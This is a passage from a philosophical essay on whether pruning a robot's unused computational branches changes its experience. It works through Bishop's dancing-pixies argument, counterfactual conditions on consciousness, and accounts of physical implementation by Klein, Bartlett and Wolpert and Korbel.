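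Mallah concludes that, for a computationalist, Bishop's series is equivalent to a series of ever smaller brains. He describes Bishop as replacing working components with dummies that go through a fixed sequence of states. If a dummy contributes nothing to experience, a brain full of dummies has no more experience than one with gaps. The half-pruned robot would lose its experience part by part without noticing.

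An adding machine shows why this equivalence is doubtful. Suppose the machine adds two-digit numbers, with a separate component for each column that looks up answers in a table. The table for the units column has 100 entries, one for each pair of digits. The table for the tens column has 200, because it must also allow for a carried one. Adding 23 and 45 uses one entry from each table and leaves the other 298 unused.

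Mallah would remove the whole units column, which is doing part of the addition, and send the tens column a signal that there is nothing to carry. Bishop would delete only the 298 idle entries, which would be used only if the numbers were different. The units column would still receive a 3 and a 5, look up the answer and produce an 8.

Mallah's reason for thinking that experience must diminish also applies only to his own series, which ends with no brain at all, when everyone agrees that no experience remains. Bishop's series ends with R2, which still does everything R1 did on this input except any tests that the pruning removed. Whether R2 has R1's experiences is the question in dispute. Someone who accepts the activity thesis can agree with Mallah about every partial brain, because each removal reduces the physical activity, and still hold that careful pruning leaves experience unchanged.

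The addition example makes the equivalence look more natural than it is, because knowledge plausibly depends on counterfactuals. A column that would output 8 whatever digits it received hardly knows that 3 plus 5 equals 8. But, as in Bishop's reply to Fletcher about recognising words, a machine might lose the knowledge and still have the experience that went with it.

Mallah shows that a computationalist can describe the intermediate robots without supposing that red turns to pink or that all experience stops at once, so Bishop can't make his case just by asking what it is like to be one of them. But to treat the two series as equivalent, Mallah has to assume that a part contributes nothing to experience once it has lost its counterfactuals, however much it still does. He needs a reason to think that deleting 298 idle entries reduces what the two entries in use contribute to experience.

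## Is it absurd for experience to depend on what would have happened?

Many people doubt that Mallah could find such a reason, because they can't see how a part that does nothing throughout a run could affect what the run feels like. Their doubt combines three complaints: that this dependence would be non-physical, would break the activity thesis, and is absurd. The *defender*, a computationalist who keeps the counterfactual requirement for experience as well as for computation, has to answer all three.

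### Is it a form of dualism?

In *Dancing with Pixies*, Bishop called it a form of dualism to let never-entered states affect experience. On this view, physics describes what happens, and the same things happen in R1 and R2, so any difference in their experiences must come from something outside physics. In *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, Chrisley takes Bishop to mean that, under the view he rejects, two states could differ in experience even if they otherwise differed only in their counterfactual properties, which are non-physical.

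Chrisley replies that counterfactual properties are physical. If two machines in the same surroundings would respond differently to a green square, they can't be exact physical copies. One has a lever, a wire or a row of memory cells that the other lacks or has in a different position. Bishop accepted the premise of this reply in 2009, when he wrote that computational structure supervenes on physical structure and that physically identical brains must be computationally identical. The defender can therefore hold that experience depends on the whole computational structure, including unused branches, and still accept that experience supervenes on the physical.

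Ordinary explanations also rely on what would have happened. Suppose a laptop unlocks when its owner types the right password. We say it unlocked because the password was right, which implies that a wrong one would have failed. A second laptop has a fault and accepts any password. If both owners type the right password, both laptops unlock, but only the first unlocks because the password was right. Nobody infers that the first laptop contains something non-physical. Chrisley calls the appeal to counterfactual properties "the lifeblood of normal, physical, causal explanation". He adds that if Bishop's argument worked, computational states couldn't explain anything, even what a computer computes.

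Bishop can partly answer Chrisley's last point. He can agree that counterfactuals help to explain why a laptop unlocked but deny that they affect what anything feels like, just as he told Fletcher that recognising a word and having an experience are different matters. But he would then have to give up the charge of dualism, because he would be accepting that counterfactual properties are physical and claiming only that they are the wrong physical properties for experience.

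Bishop also complained in 2002 that code the computer never executes would have a direct causal influence on experience. The defender doesn't need any such influence. When a man dies abroad, his wife becomes a widow at that moment, even before any news reaches her. His death can make her a widow without acting on her because being a widow partly consists in a fact about him. Similarly, an unused branch could be one of the conditions that make activity elsewhere in the robot an experience of red, without sending anything to the rest of the robot.

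The comparison also shows why people remain uneasy. A woman can be a widow for a week without feeling any different, but an experience seems to depend only on the subject's state at the time.

### Giving up the activity thesis

The physical difference between the robots may lie entirely in idle parts, so it isn't enough to defend the activity thesis. If Bishop keeps every test and moves only the levers for outcomes that don't occur, the defender has to say that two systems with identical physical activity can have different experiences.

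*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of objections to machine consciousness, presents the problem as a mismatch between computation, which depends on what could have happened, and consciousness, which presumably depends only on what does happen. In support, it cites Klein's observation that anaesthesia presumably works by blocking mechanisms that would otherwise have been active.

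Anaesthesia suggests that activity matters, but it can't show that nothing else does. A drug that stops neurons from firing removes both their activity and their readiness to fire. Most evidence from living brains has the same limitation, because activity and dispositions usually change together. Bartlett thinks that idle parts are irrelevant, but he says in *Against the necessity of functional roles for conscious experience* that the evidence shows at best that neural activity is necessary for human experience, not that experience consists of neural activity alone.

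*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) proposes that consciousness depends on counterfactuals, but only on those that belong to parts active in the actual run. On this view, replaying a trace involves too few counterfactuals for consciousness. A component that is idle in the actual run, and could be removed without affecting the present dynamics, doesn't count as part of the relevant structure. Maudlin ended up close to this position when he suggested that a system's activity should support the counterfactuals directly.

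This proposal rules out a mere recording, but accepting it seems to concede most of Bishop's argument. The levers he moves are idle, so moving them couldn't change the robot's experience. A computationalist who accepts the proposal also gives up Chalmers's version of the requirement, which covers idle parts too.

### Speed or stopping power?

In his online reply to Bishop, Chalmers grants that it may be hard at first to see how mere sensitivity to inputs that never arrive could affect an intrinsic property such as consciousness. But he finds it hard to see how any physical property could affect consciousness. He thinks the connection between physical properties and consciousness is contingent, meaning that it could have been different. In that case, some of the physical properties that matter may be dispositions, which he doesn't find especially difficult to accept.

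A disposition is a readiness to behave in a certain way, such as a glass's fragility. An *occurrent* property consists in something happening now, such as the glass's shattering. In his 2012 paper on computational theories of experience, Bartlett maintains that experiences are occurrent and therefore can't depend on idle machinery. He compares them to the speed of a car whose brake line ruptures. The car immediately loses its ability to stop properly, but its speed doesn't change. If experience is like speed, disabling an idle part makes no difference to it, but if it is like stopping power, it can disappear without anything else happening.

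Pain seems more like speed than like stopping power. It goes on for a while, gets better or worse, and is hard to ignore, whereas stopping power involves nothing happening until someone presses the brake pedal. Maudlin's observation that experiences occur at definite times is less helpful, because the car also loses its stopping power at a definite time.

The choice may be too narrow, though. An event can be happening now and still be the kind of event it is because of a disposition. Bartlett's later paper gives the example of braking, although he uses it for another purpose. When a driver brakes, the pedal goes down and the pads press against the discs. These events count as braking only because they are disposed to slow the wheels. If someone takes the wheels off and presses the pedal, the pads still press against the discs, but the car isn't braking.

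The defender can treat experience in the same way. An experience would be an activity, as Bartlett insists, but the activity would count as an experience only in a system with the right dispositions. Philosophers commonly distinguish the *core realizer* of a pain, which is the activity most directly involved, from its *total realizer*, which also includes whatever must be in place for that activity to play the role of pain. The total realizer can therefore include idle parts.

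Many theories already make experience depend on dispositions. Bartlett lists Michael Tye's view that experiences must be "poised" to affect beliefs and desires, and Peter Carruthers's view that they must be disposed to cause thoughts about themselves. These philosophers can hardly regard all such dependence as absurd. But Bartlett points out that arguments against this part of their theories have received little attention, so the theories' popularity doesn't show that many people have considered a case like R2 and accepted the result.

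Visual experience gives a more specific reason to take dispositions seriously. Someone looking at a cup sees it as having a back, although the back is out of sight. According to the *sensorimotor contingency theory*, developed by Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, seeing involves a practical grasp of how sensations would change with movement. Chrisley understands the viewer's expectations about these changes as dispositions to produce the computational states that would correspond to the sensations after each movement. How the cup looks now would then depend partly on movements the viewer never makes.

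This would be a real case of experience depending on what would have happened only if the expectation is just a disposition. If the brain actively predicts what the back of the cup looks like, the prediction is part of its present activity, which is consistent with the activity thesis. The theory also gives a reason to think some branches matter, such as those that deal with moving around the cup, but no obvious reason to think every entry in R1's table matters to seeing a red square.

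Someone might argue more generally that experiences get their character from contrasts, so that nothing could look red to a creature that couldn't see any other colour. Bishop considered a similar idea about pleasure and pain in a 2004 footnote. He wrote that even if feeling pleasure required feeling pain, there would be no reason to suppose that someone who couldn't feel pleasure would feel nothing when given a painful stimulus. The example suggests that the defender could take a more modest position, that losing a branch alters an experience without ending it. But that still contradicts the activity thesis, because the experience would change while the activity stayed the same.

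### Antony's case

The same dispute arises about brains. In 1994 the philosopher Michael Antony used a case about a man called Sam to argue against *functionalism*, the view that what makes a state a pain is its causal role. Bartlett describes the case in detail:

1. At time t1, a region of Sam's brain becomes active and he starts to feel pain.
2. A signal sets off towards another region, which plans actions such as looking for aspirin.
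3. At t2, when the signal is halfway there, someone uses an imaginary technology to disable the planning region, which has not yet been active.
4. The activity in the pain region can no longer cause Sam to plan anything, so it has lost part of the causal role that functionalists consider necessary for pain.

If functionalism is right, damage to an inactive part of Sam's brain should make his pain stop at t2. One lost connection may not be enough to do this, but Antony says that we can disable as many regions as the functionalist considers necessary.

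A functionalist might reply that the pain region keeps its disposition, as a fragile vase stays fragile when wrapped in bubble wrap. Antony answers that this makes functional roles too easy to have. The temperature of his coffee cup would also cause a plan for finding aspirin if someone connected the cup to the right equipment, so by this reasoning the temperature could be a pain. Functionalists avoid this result by requiring the other parts to be in place.

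The voltage clamp in Gidon, Aru and Larkum's simulation resembles the bubble wrap around the vase, because it leaves the neurons intact but would prevent any other response. A defender of counterfactual conditions might say that the neurons keep their dispositions and therefore their experience. This is plausible, but the defender must then explain why an external device that prevents a response is harmless when an internal change with the same effect is not. If the defender instead counts only what would actually happen, the clamp is as destructive to experience as pruning, although it does nothing to the neurons while the light is green.

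Antony concludes that Sam still feels pain after t2. He relies on the intuition that "manipulating a system's inactive or unused parts can have no effect" on its experience at the time. Bartlett shares the intuition but thinks it leads to a stalemate. Functionalists hold that mental states are relational, so they expect an inactive part to matter if the pain consists partly in a relation to it. Neither Antony's intuition nor Bishop's claim that it is implausible for unentered states to matter shows that functionalists are wrong.

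Sam's case is less clear-cut than Bishop's because disabling the planning region soon changes what happens. If the signal travels 10 centimetres at 10 metres a second, it arrives after a hundredth of a second. The region is disabled halfway through, so every other event stays unchanged for only five thousandths of a second. The region then stays silent when it should have become active. Bishop's robot never needs the pruned branches during the run, so it could continue for hours after the pruning without any event being different.

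### The grimace and the tail-lights

Bartlett tries to end the stalemate with a principle he calls the *Constraint on Experiential Change*. According to this principle, if someone is attending to an experience, a change in it will immediately cause a change in how they are disposed to think, feel or behave. His main evidence is everyday observation, such as that people can attend to a pain and tell a doctor how bad it is. He doesn't present the principle as true by definition.

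Bartlett adds that Sam is grimacing with pain and that the planning region plays no part in causing the grimace. Disabling that region therefore can't immediately stop the grimace, but ending the pain very likely would stop it. He concludes that disabling the region doesn't end the pain.

His own car example shows what is wrong with this. A switch under the brake pedal turns on the tail-lights, so removing the wheels can't turn them off. Ending the braking usually does, because drivers stop braking by lifting their foot. That doesn't mean a car without wheels is braking whenever its tail-lights are on. Similarly, when a pain ends in everyday life, something in the brain's activity changes, and that change can stop a grimace. In the defender's case, the pain ends but the activity stays the same, so it will still produce the grimace.

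Bartlett expects functionalists to say that another state, which he calls "schmain", takes over from the pain and keeps Sam grimacing. He objects that this commits them to the remarkably bold prediction that the procedure could be repeated on hundreds of people, ending the pain each time, without stopping a single grimace. The same would have to hold for many other experiences and reactions, and functionalists would need to explain both why the experience changes and why the behaviour doesn't.

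The behaviour is easy to explain, because nothing that causes it has changed, but the change in experience is much harder to explain. We know what braking is, so we can say why a car without wheels isn't braking. Nobody can give a similar explanation of why activity in one part of a brain should stop hurting when an inactive part loses its ability to respond. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* cites a similar demand from Tomer Fekete and Shimon Edelman, that anyone who claims experience depends on potentiality must explain how. Chalmers can answer that nobody has explained how experience depends on activity either, but that leaves both views equally unexplained and gives no reason to prefer his.

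Functionalists could avoid the problem by counting a part as relevant to an experience only if it can influence all the experience's usual effects. The planning region would then be irrelevant to Sam's pain, because it can't influence the grimace. Bartlett argues that this concedes the argument, because it might turn out that only the core activity influences every effect. That activity would then be enough for the pain, and no disposition would be necessary.

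### Could a report settle it?

Bartlett says the best way to decide would be to run an experiment like Antony's. As evidence that it is physically possible, he cites the *Wada test*, in which doctors inject sodium amobarbital through the carotid artery to shut down one hemisphere of the brain and find out which side handles a patient's language and memory. A more precise version might use a drug that instantly prevented the neurons in a small area from firing. If those neurons would have been silent anyway, the drug would remove their ability to fire without changing their activity.

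The Wada test shows only that doctors can disable a large part of the brain while the rest keeps working. It doesn't show what disabling an idle part would do, because the hemisphere was active before the injection. Even the imagined drug might change the brain's activity. A neuron that isn't firing still maintains a voltage and receives signals from other neurons, and altering its chemistry would alter some of that activity. Brain injuries are no better as evidence. Bartlett knows of no study in which damage to the prefrontal cortex, which helps with planning, also reduced a patient's ability to feel pain. But he accepts that a functionalist could attribute this to a lack of controls or to the damage being in the wrong places.

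Suppose that someone solved all these problems and disabled only silent neurons, with no effect on anything else. The obvious next step would be to ask Sam whether he was still in pain, but his answer would not help:

| Sam's answer | What someone who accepts the activity thesis can say | What the defender can say |
|---|---|---|
| "It hurts as much as before" | The pain is the same | He would say this even if the pain had gone |
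| "It has stopped hurting" | The drug must have changed some activity | The drug must have changed some activity |

Sam's answer, like the robots' reports, is part of the activity that the removal is supposed to leave unchanged. If the experimenter waited until the drug wore off and asked Sam what the last minute had been like, Sam would rely on memories formed by that same activity. He would remember a minute of continuous pain whether or not he had felt it.

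The same difficulty affects real experiments on inactive neurons. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Integrated Information Theory & Predictive Processing Accounts of Consciousness* (2025) describes an international project to investigate whether inactive neurons could contribute to consciousness, as integrated information theory holds. The researchers plan to combine behavioural tests with brain imaging, electrical recordings and optogenetics, a method of controlling neurons with light. If disabling inactive neurons changes a subject's behaviour, those neurons must have been affecting activity elsewhere, and someone who accepts the activity thesis can explain the result. If the behaviour stays the same, a defender of integrated information theory can say that the experience changed unnoticed.

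Experiments could still favour one side indirectly. A theory that explained many other facts about experience might also imply that dispositions matter, and scientists might accept what it implies about R2 as they accept other consequences they can't check. Bartlett's argument is best read as a case for assuming the opposite. Every experience we can check is closely tied to thought and behaviour, so he thinks we should assume the same is true in Sam's case unless someone gives a good reason to think otherwise. This is a reasonable preference for the simpler view, but it falls well short of showing that the defender's view is absurd.

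### What the defender has to accept

A defender can hold that R1 sees red and R2 doesn't without contradiction or dualism. But the position has consequences that computationalists seldom spell out. Moving a robot's idle levers could end its pain, though it would go on complaining in the same words. Similarly, a drug that disabled only idle neurons might stop a dentist's patients from feeling any pain, though they would all scream as before and later remember the pain.

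Chrisley accepts a related consequence for science. He argues that if computationalism is true, researchers can't find the physical correlates of an experience by considering only what is occurring in the brain at the time. They also have to find out what the brain would have done in other circumstances. A complete recording of every neuron wouldn't be enough, because R1 and R2 could produce the same recording.

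The defender must also explain why we should believe all this. No report could reveal the difference, so the reasons must come from the theory itself. The main one is that without the counterfactual requirement, computationalists need some other way to deny that a cup of tea has the robot's experiences.

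## If the pruned robot has experiences, must a rock have them too?

Computationalists may have another way to deny that a cup of tea or a rock has experiences, because Bishop needs two steps to reach that conclusion and pruning supports only one of them. Suppose he is right about pruning, and R1 still sees red after losing every unused branch. R1 is still a robot with a camera, a memory and a speaker, and its parts still act on one another as the run requires. To get from R1 to a rock, Bishop has to replace that whole mechanism with an object that matches it only under a list of labels.

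### Two robots called R2

Bishop uses the name R2 both for a robot driven by a rock and for what is left of R1 after pruning, which he calls "a copy of the second robot". But the pruned robot copies the rock-driven one only in that each goes through a sequence of states without branches.

No matter how many branches Bishop deletes, he changes where the transitions lead but keeps the machinery that carries them out. After the four deletions, the five-state controller's own levers or circuits still move it from Look to Check.

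Building the rock-driven robot differs from pruning because someone would have to replace the controller with a rock and add a device that identifies the rock's physical state at each moment, looks it up in a list, and plays "red" when that is the listed output. The list already contains the robot's whole trace in the right order, so the rock only serves to distinguish one moment from the next, which a clock would do better. Bishop's conclusion goes further, since it concerns any open physical system, including an ordinary rock with no speaker or device to read the list.

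If the input changes during the run, deleting unused branches may not leave a single line of states. When someone works the brake partway through, Turing's wheel may stay in q3 at one moment and leave it for q1 at another. The run took both branches, so neither can be deleted. To turn this wheel into clockwork, Bishop would have to give it a separate position for each moment, which adds structure. He avoids the difficulty in the pruning story by keeping the red square in place throughout.

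### What would carry the argument to the rock?

Bishop relies on the principle that hardware makes no difference. He supports it with Turing's observation that all digital computers are in a sense equivalent, which he takes to mean that the hardware does not affect the *result* of a computation. He then concludes that the computational *states* are the same whether the processor is an Intel chip or a pile of toilet rolls. But the same result doesn't guarantee the same states, because one machine can multiply by repeated addition and another by looking up a table. A computationalist can still accept the conclusion about the toilet rolls, since they are supposed to run the robot's program step by step. A rock doesn't run the program. Accepting that any hardware will do if it runs the program therefore doesn't commit a computationalist to accepting any object whose states can be paired with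 those of one run.

If R2 still sees red after pruning, the unused branches are not *necessary* for the experience. Bishop would conclude that following the single remaining path is *sufficient*, but this doesn't follow. A car drives as before without the spare wheel in its boot, but the same car might pass the same places at the same times on the back of a lorry without anyone driving it.

The activity thesis doesn't justify the step from the robot to the rock either, because it implies nothing about systems whose physical activity differs. A rock warming in the sun has none of the events that take place in R2. When Bishop adopted Maudlin's thesis in 2009, he strengthened the argument that pruning doesn't change experience, but not the argument that extends experience to the rock.

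A second gradual series could lead from the pruned robot to a rock, but someone who thinks the experience fades along the way can point to what has changed. The series might begin by disconnecting the robot's parts one at a time and driving each with its own timer, then merge the timers into a single counter, and finally swap the counter for a rock. With suitable labels, the trace would survive every stage, but each disconnection would remove a cause that the run was using. When Bishop deleted idle branches, a defender of the counterfactual requirement could not point to any such change.

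The argument therefore needs a further premise, that experience depends only on the trace. An objection that Bishop discusses in *A Cognitive Computation Fallacy?* makes this clearer. Suppose someone sampled the states of a human brain often enough to capture everything it did, then labelled the states of a rock to match. By the same reasoning, either the rock is conscious or the person isn't. Bishop replies that his argument targets the claim that experience comes from going through the states of a discrete machine. It does not apply to theories that identify experience with a physical process in the brain and its surroundings.

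That is a fair reply, but it also helps his opponents. A computationalist can say that the process in the pruned robot matters too, because its parts affect one another as the program specifies, and that a list of labels leaves this out. The computationalist can then accept pruning, give up Chalmers's requirement for experience, and still deny that the rock sees red.

### The counter's claim to be a mechanism

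Bishop can argue that labelled objects do not pass through their states merely by chance. In the 2002 paper he stresses that his counter's movement is lawful. Each reading "contains the provision to force it" to the next one, so, he says, being in q1 caused the counter to enter q2.

He is right about the constant run, in which the counter would have made the correct transition from other readings too. So a computationalist can't exclude the counter by calling its transitions accidental.

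His 2009 example is less successful. The brake on Turing's wheel is now on for the first two moments and off for the rest, and Bishop matches the run with a wheel that has six positions and simply turns:

| Moment | t1 | t2 | t3 | t4 | t5 | t6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in Turing's machine | on | on | off | off | off | off |
| Position of the six-place wheel | W1 | W2 | W3 | W4 | W5 | W6 |
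| Label | q1 | q1 | q1 | q2 | q3 | q1 |

The labels give the right trace. But in Turing's table, a wheel in q1 with the brake on stays in q1, and the run uses that entry twice. The six-place wheel is in q1 at W3. If the brake had been on then, the wheel would still have turned to W4, which is q2. So the wheel fails to follow an entry that the run uses, even if we ignore the unused entries.

Bishop's own definition rules this out. It requires that, for every transition in the table, any physical state and input that match it must cause a state that matches the correct next state. His six-place wheel meets this condition only for the combinations of position and brake that occur.

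The two examples differ in their input. With the brake always off, q1 has one successor, and a counter can be labelled so that every q1 reading is followed by a q2 reading. When the same state has to lead to different next states on different inputs, a device that ignores its input will fail even for the entries in use. Bishop's robot in front of an unchanging red square is the most favourable case for the counter.

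### A robot, a counter and a rock

The three systems differ in more than reliability. The table compares them on four points, assuming that Bishop pruned the robot by redirecting unused outcomes and keeping the tests.

| | Pruned robot | Counter | Rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does each state lawfully lead to the next? | Yes | Yes | Only if nothing disturbs it, unless the labels follow a clock inside it |
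| Do its states recur? | Yes, if the run contains a loop | No | No |
| Do separate parts vary and interact as the program requires? | Yes, in the ways the run used | No | No |
| Can someone fix the mapping before the run? | Yes, from the design | Yes, if they know the robot's trace | Only if they know the trace and can predict the rock's states |

A robot is an open system too, so its complete physical state never repeats. But each time the five-state controller returns to Look, the same levers are in the same places, and the same mechanism takes it to Check. The readings c1 and c4 on a counter have no such thing in common. The label "Look" therefore refers to a real feature of the controller. Recurrence should not be a condition for experience, though. An engineer could build the controller as a long row of separate mechanisms, each used once, and nobody has given a reason to think that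 this would end an experience that the loop produced.

Separate parts matter more. A car's milometer has parts that interact, because the tens wheel moves on when the units wheel passes 9, but they interact only in the way counting requires. In R1 the camera changes what is in the image store, the contents of the store change what the colour detector does, and the detector's result changes what the speaker plays. The milometer's wheels don't act on one another in that pattern, and neither do the parts of a rock, unless by an extraordinary coincidence. Labelling one whole reading of the counter "image store full of red and detector active" hides this difference, because the label names two parts and the counter has no two parts that correspond to them.

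The fourth point concerns Hofstadter's complaint that the labels come too late. Bishop answers with a second, identical run. This works for the robot and for a counter that someone can reset to c1, but not for the rock. Putnam's argument requires a rock that never returns to an earlier state, so a list pairing Monday's rock states with the robot's trace would not apply to any of Tuesday's states. To label Tuesday's states in advance, someone would need to predict them in full detail.

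Still, being unable to write the labels in advance can't settle whether a rock has experiences. If a pairing exists, it exists whether or not anyone could have written it down. But the need to label the rock's states afterwards does show that the match comes from the labelling. The controller's designer needs only five labels for a run of any length, while the rock's labeller needs a new line for every moment and copies the order of the lines from the robot.

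### Five entries out of eight

In 2008 the philosopher Colin Klein proposed an account that agrees with Bishop that pruning doesn't change experience, but denies that a rock must have experiences if the pruned robot does. Klein gave the name *superfluous structure problem* to a difficulty that Maudlin had raised. Machinery that stands still during a run, such as the blocked copies of Klara, seems necessary for the computation but irrelevant to the experience. If both are true, experience can't depend on computation.

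Klein denies that the machinery is necessary for the computation. He adopts a *dispositional* theory of implementation, on which a machine carries out an entry in its table because it is disposed to make that transition. The disposition comes from intrinsic properties of the machine's material, such as the shape of a gear, which it has whatever its surroundings. On this theory, the activity of computing consists entirely of changes to those properties, so the computation doesn't need structure that plays no part in the changes.

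It follows that a machine can implement a program on some inputs without implementing it on all of them. This is *episodic implementation*. In Klein's example, a machine table has eight entries, and one run uses five of them. The machine needs *standing dispositions* for those five, which it keeps throughout the run even when it is not exercising them, but it needs none for the other three. It might have jammed on an input that required one of those three, but on this input it carries out an episode of the program, which can correspond to an episode of experience.

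By this test, the five-state controller needs only three of its fifteen entries while the red square is in place, so Bishop can delete the other twelve without affecting the episode. R2 keeps R1's experiences, and Klein can accept this and remain a computationalist.

The rock is different because its changes from q1 to q2 need not come from a single disposition. Each change may involve a different pair of physical states given those labels, and sunlight or a passing lorry may be part of the cause. Hardcastle, who also tied particular experiences to current activity, was willing to accept that a chance arrangement of leaves could have an experience. Because Klein requires more than the right arrangement, he can deny that the rock has experiences.

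Klein's later work supports keeping the two issues apart. *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* (Klein 2019) uses the name "exploding implementation" for arguments that any sufficiently complex object implements any finite-state automaton. Klein points out that Maudlin's argument does not need this conclusion. Maudlin assumes that suitable counterfactual restrictions block it, and he argues against the narrower claim that some Turing machine can be conscious.

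Maudlin keeps the counterfactual restrictions, finds that they conflict with the activity thesis, and blames computationalism. Bishop instead uses the conflict to remove the restrictions for experience, and then argues that without them computationalism would give rocks experiences too. A philosopher convinced by Maudlin therefore need not accept any conclusion about rocks.

### Bartlett's dilemma

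In his 2012 paper, Bartlett objects that Klein's position fails because a rock could go through the same physical activity as Klein's machine while lacking the dispositions that Klein requires. If the activity thesis is true, the rock has the same experiences as the machine. Klein must then either accept that the rock has experiences or say that two systems with the same activity can differ in experience, and he had hoped to avoid both.

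The strength of this objection depends on what it takes for a rock to match the machine's activity. If matching under labels is enough, the objection fails, because the activity thesis concerns what physically happens, and labels don't turn a rock's vibrations into movements of gears. If the match has to be physical, hardly any rocks qualify. Bartlett's rock would then be more like Hinckfuss's pail of water, where the right events happen by chance. It would be odd for a computationalist to accept that such an object has an experience for a few seconds, but that is far from accepting that every cup of tea has experiences.

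But the dilemma does expose a problem with requiring a "standing" disposition. The controller uses its transition from Look to Check at t1 and again at t4. Suppose that at t2, while the controller is in Check, someone unhooks the lever that produces this transition, then hooks it up again at t3. The controller's run goes exactly as before. Yet if the experience requires the disposition to stand throughout the run, unhooking an idle lever interrupts the experience. This is a smaller version of the rusting chains case, and it conflicts with the activity thesis in the same way.

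Klein's defender could instead require each disposition only at the moment it is used. The lever would then have to be able to take the controller to Check only at t1 and t4, when it does so. Unused dispositions would no longer matter, which would remove the conflict. But a rock could more easily meet this requirement, because at any moment it is presumably disposed to enter whatever state it enters next, given its surroundings. The defender would need another condition to exclude the rock.

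### Conditionals for the parts in use

A natural compromise, which we can call the *used-entry condition*, keeps Chalmers's strong conditionals only for the entries a run uses. If the machine were in Look with a red square in view, it would have to go to Check, however it had reached Look, but what it would do with a green square doesn't matter.

The condition excludes Bishop's six-place wheel, which would mishandle the brake in W3, and a rock that a change in the weather could put into a state without a label. The pruned controller satisfies the condition. So does a controller whose dead green wire someone has cut, because the entry in use covers only the case where the red wire is live and the green wire is dead.

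The counter also satisfies this condition, provided the square stays red. We can label readings c1, c4 and c7 "Look", c2 and c5 "Check", and c3 and c6 "Say red", and continue the pattern for later readings. Every Look reading then leads to a Check reading, every Check reading to a Say red reading, and every Say red reading to a Look reading. The square has no effect on the counter, but the condition doesn't require a response to any colour except red. Ordinary objects contain natural clocks, so most rocks would satisfy the compromise condition too.

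The condition does better if the states have separate parts, as in Chalmers's combinatorial-state automata. It then applies to each part. One region must hold the image, another must detect its colour, and the first must cause each change in the second during the run. The counter and most rocks fail because they have no such regions. Maudlin's arm fails too, because the arm causes every change and the water in one trough never affects what happens at the next. His machine could pass if the floats drove the arm, even without copies of Klara.

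This version still brings in counterfactuals about combinations the run never enters, because they follow from what the parts do when they are in use. In the ring of three switches, a run that enters only three of the eight combinations still uses both entries in every switch's rule. Anyone who accepts strong conditionals for those six entries can work out what the ring would do from all eight combinations, including the five that the run never entered.

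Whether that is a problem depends on whether someone can remove the conditionals without changing the activity. The voltage clamp seems to do so, but Klein's emphasis on intrinsic properties supports the reply that clamped neurons keep their dispositions, and with them their experience. The activity thesis also implies that the experience remains. To separate the two views, Bishop would need a change inside the neurons that altered only how they would respond in other combinations and left every current event the same.

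Bishop can hardly do this with the ring, because every part of every rule is used at some point. He would have to disable entries between uses, as with the unhooked lever. A computationalist who requires each conditional to hold only when it is used can reply that this doesn't affect the experience. The resulting view says that an experience requires certain parts to cause changes in one another, but it requires nothing of idle parts. It accepts that the experience survives every deletion in Bishop's series, and it still denies that the rock has experiences. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* defends a related view.

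The compromise is incomplete until its supporters say how finely a machine must be divided into parts. If the whole controller is one part, a counter meets the condition. If every neuron or transistor is a separate part, the counter fails, but so might a robot that saw red using a slightly different circuit. Chalmers asks for a fine grain without saying how fine it must be for experience, and the pruning argument doesn't settle it.

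### Which recent accounts of implementation would help?

Philosophers and physicists have continued to propose limits on how a physical system may be mapped onto a computation. Most of these proposals concern computation, not experience, so Bishop could accept them and still deny that the limits apply to experience. A limit also doesn't help a computationalist here if it depends on unused branches, because pruning removes them.

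The philosopher Paul Schweizer defends the most permissive view, the *Simple Mapping Account*, on which a physical system performs a computation if some mapping pairs its states with the computation's states so that the physical transitions reflect the abstract ones. He thinks this is the natural standard because it starts from the mathematical theory of computation and adds no substantive assumptions. The account sets no conditions on unused branches, so a rock can perform the computation in the robot's run. Combined with computationalism about experience, the account implies Bishop's pixies without any pruning. The obvious response is to keep the account for computation and explain experience some other way.

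*Computation in Context* (2024) distinguishes *unlimited pancomputationalism*, roughly the view that every physical system implements every computation, from the claim that physical computation is therefore trivial. Someone can accept the first without accepting the second, perhaps because the setting in which people use a device makes one of its computations the relevant one. A computationalist about experience can't easily use this defence, because if implementing the right program is enough for seeing red, a rock that implements it sees red however people use the rock.

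In *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), Oron Shagrir discusses the triviality results and ways to avoid them in a chapter on computation as implementation. Shagrir is known for a semantic view, on which a system's states must also represent something for it to compute. That condition does not directly concern unused branches. The pruned robot's image store might still represent a red square, whereas no state of a rock does. But many theories of representation explain what a state represents partly by what would have caused it, and a defender who relied on one of them would reintroduce counterfactuals.

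### Hiding the computation in the labels

The most explicit recent restriction comes from *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025), by the physicists David Wolpert and Jan Korbel. The paper distinguishes computers that people have built from systems such as brains, ant colonies and slime moulds. An engineer who builds a computer has a "computational blueprint", a mapping from physical states to logical ones that exists before the machine starts. Nobody has such a blueprint for a brain, so computationalists who think that brains compute can't exclude a rock merely because its states are mapped to logical ones only later.

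Wolpert and Korbel describe both the physical system and the computation by rules for how their states change. Let *f* give the later states of the physical system and *g* those of the computation, and let φ(*y*) be the set of physical states that stand for the computational state *y*. The physical system *emulates* the computation if, for every state *y* and all times *t* and *t*′ in the set under consideration,

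f(t, t′, φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(t, t′, y))

If the physical system starts in any state that stands for *y*, it must end up in a state that stands for whatever *y* turns into. In the simplest case, an endless counter emulates Turing's wheel with the brake off. The readings c1, c4, c7 and so on stand for q1, and one tick takes each of them to a reading that stands for q2.

The condition covers every state of the computation, including those a particular run never enters, so this account does need unused branches. Putnam's rock fails the condition because its labels cover only the states in one run. In the published version, which is stricter about labels, Wolpert and Korbel (2026) require the sets of physical states to divide up all the system's possible states, so that every state has a label.

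That still doesn't exclude a clock with a dial. We can treat the robot's whole input as part of its starting state, give the dial a setting for each possible start, and label every clock reading with the state the robot would have reached by then. The formula then holds for every start. But whoever writes the labels has to work out the robot's entire run from each start, and the clock only counts.

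Wolpert and Korbel describe this problem as the computation being "hidden" in the mapping. They say researchers very often assume that this is forbidden but almost never state the assumption. In the extreme case, the label on the starting state already contains the answer, and the physical system need not do anything. They propose limiting how hard the mapping may be to compute, for example by requiring that the time it takes grow no faster than some power of the length of the state's description. A clock reading of about a million takes 20 binary digits to write. Doubling the length of the run adds only one digit but, unless there is a shortcut, doubles the work of finding the label. The clock and dial would therefore break the limit for most interesting machines.

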